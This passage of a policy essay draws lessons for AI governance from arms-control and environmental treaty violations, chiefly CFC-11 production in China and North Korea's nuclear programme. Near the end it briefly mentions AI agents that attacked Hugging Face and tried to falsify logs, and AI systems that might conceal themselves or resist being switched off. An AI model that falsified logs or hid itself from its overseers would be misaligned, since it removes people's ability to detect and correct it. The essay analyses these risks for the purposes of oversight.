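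Montzka and colleagues considered innocent explanations for the slower decline of CFC-11, since old foam leaks the gas and changes in air currents can also slow its decline. Most emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between the hemispheres had grown by half. In their simulations, this difference grew only when emissions rose. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with industrial chemicals from eastern Asia. The researchers concluded that somebody was probably making the gas without reporting it, though air currents might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions.

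A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. There were too few monitoring stations near other possible sources to locate the rest of the global increase.

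The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, gathered evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11. Traders said the gas made better foam at a lower price, according to the group's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*. Yang (2024) reports in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* that the group attributes the timing to two policy changes. China tightened its building standards in 2012, and in 2013 it began phasing out a substitute for CFC-11, which made the substitute more expensive. If the group is right, restricting the substitute made it more profitable to use CFC-11 illegally.

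The Chinese government disputed the group's report but started inspecting companies. According to the government's own account in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), officials inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018. They shut down three secret plants in 2018 and 2019, including one behind a seafood workshop. From June 2019, inspectors working in two-week shifts watched all 16 producers of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material.

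CFC-11 emissions from eastern China fell back to their earlier level in 2019. Exposing the violation had taken about five years, while bringing the emissions down took little more than a year. The recovery was incomplete because foam and other products in the region may contain up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 that can still escape.

The penalties were small. In China's first criminal case over ozone-destroying gases, a company had used 850 tonnes over three years. It was fined 700,000 yuan and forfeited 1.4 million yuan in profits, and one employee got ten months in prison, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*. If 1.4 million yuan was the whole profit, a company that cared only about money would have broken the law whenever it thought the chance of getting caught was below two thirds.

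Yang notes that China itself avoided any formal penalty under the treaty. She also reports that monitoring has since raised suspicions about Chinese emissions of two other controlled gases, HFC-23 and methyl bromide, so the crackdown may not have deterred other companies for long.

### A country that left in the open

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. Within months, they found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and two reactors.

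That deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

The inspectors did their job in North Korea, but nobody had a response that was both strong enough and safe enough. An attack on the reactor could have started a war within artillery range of Seoul, and the United Nations sanctions that followed the first nuclear test didn't persuade the country to give up the bomb.

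Most other countries didn't follow. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. India, Israel and Pakistan, three of the four newer nuclear states that the Free Beacon cites against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, never joined it, and Israel probably had a weapon before the treaty took effect. The fourth, North Korea, left the treaty, and no other member did so in the following two decades.

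The Free Beacon mostly credits American power, arguing that most US allies went without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them. It adds that South Korea and Japan are reconsidering because they are less sure of that protection. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that governments will forgo a dangerous technology if they have another way to feel safe, so it isn't a reason to give up on restraint.

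### What separated the cases

| Case | Who broke the restraint, and why | How long before others knew | Response | Whether others followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited babies | One scientist, for recognition and expected profit | Until he announced the births | Prison, a fine and a new criminal law | Nobody announced another birth in the following years |
| Soviet biological weapons | A government that distrusted its rival | 4 years from the treaty to the first strong suspicion, 14 to firm evidence | Private pressure and visits | Iraq and South Africa had programmes, but the United States didn't restart its own |
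| CFC-11 | Small companies, for cheaper and better foam | About 5 years | Raids, small fines and control of the raw material | Suspicions about two other gases |
| North Korea | A government that wanted a nuclear deterrent | Months after inspections began | Negotiation, then sanctions | No other member left in the next two decades |

The CFC-11 violation was the easiest to contain. The gas left a physical trace that foreign scientists could measure without anyone's permission. The harm built up slowly, so a five-year delay was bad but not disastrous. The companies were saving money on a product they could make another way, and their own government was strong enough to shut them down.

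North Korea also left a trace, and it took years to build a bomb. But its leaders thought the bomb could protect their rule, so they had an enormous amount to gain, and no higher authority could send police to stop them. A trace therefore seems to help only when somebody can act on it. Punishment also doesn't have to be severe to deter someone who has little to gain.

It is hard to say which condition matters most, because there are only four cases and the conditions tend to occur together. For example, the two defectors with the most to gain were governments, which were also the hardest to punish.

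Governments can sometimes reduce the gain from defecting. Yang attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to aligning the interests of industry in rich and poor countries. Developing countries got 10 to 15 extra years to comply, and money to help their factories switch to other chemicals. But paying for good behaviour can also go wrong. Under a separate climate scheme, companies could earn carbon credits by burning HFC-23, a waste gas, and some deliberately produced more of it to burn. An AI company paid to shut down dangerous systems might likewise build more of them to collect the payments.

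### How well this fits AI

Training a frontier model is a little like making plutonium, since both need large, expensive facilities. Connecting a finished model to the real world looks much less like any of the cases where a technology was contained. It may leave no trace outside the company, it can take minutes, and the company could gain a great deal. The only condition for containment that might hold is the threat of punishment, because a government can punish a company on its own territory, as China punished its foam makers, though nobody can safely punish the United States or China.

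Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly point out that nuclear technology has observable infrastructure and fairly narrow uses, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. They say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to check anything.

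Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example with special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. This could help control weapons, but it would do less about a civilian model with a bank account, which can cause harm without looking military.

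The control of carbon tetrachloride is a more encouraging parallel. China has many small foam companies but only 16 producers of that raw material, so it made sense to watch the producers. Chip controls depend on the same idea. But carbon tetrachloride gets used up, while a chip works for years and a trained model can be copied. Governments that start controlling chips late will have to deal with the chips and models people have already built.

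The four historical cases also didn't involve technologies that could help conceal themselves. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, and a more capable system might be better at this than the company that owns it.

A closer precedent for connecting a machine to a weapon comes from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system to help launch a nuclear counterattack if an enemy had destroyed the country's leadership. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggest that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If they are right, the state most tempted to connect an AI to its weapons may be one that is falling behind in the race to build AI.

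### The cases nobody counts

Historical records leave out violations that nobody discovered. China Daily reports that Chinese authorities handled 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and the first half of 2018 and seized 84 tonnes. The Environmental Investigation Agency puts illegal production at roughly 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. Even at the lower figure, more than eight years of seizures came to about 0.2% of one year's production. Before 2018, someone judging the treaty by its known violations would have thought that almost everyone was obeying it.

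Gene editing could have a similar problem. He Jiankui became famous because he announced what he had done, but a scientist who did the same thing for a private client would have good reason to keep it secret.

Comparing two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many violations both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 violations, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's cases, so it probably found about half of all cases, which makes the total about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four undiscovered. Embedded evaluators and outside security researchers could compare their lists of AI incidents this way. The estimate would probably be too low, because a violation hidden well enough to fool one team is more likely to fool the other.

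Cases of restraint are also easy to overlook. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all did work that could have led to a nuclear weapon and then stopped, but their decisions are much less famous than North Korea's test. Scientists who decided not to edit an embryo may have left no record. A list of famous defections therefore makes restraint look weaker than it was. Undiscovered violations have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

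The record also can't include a disaster that nobody survived. People had time to respond to all four defections, so these cases are very weak evidence about an AI system that people can't switch off.
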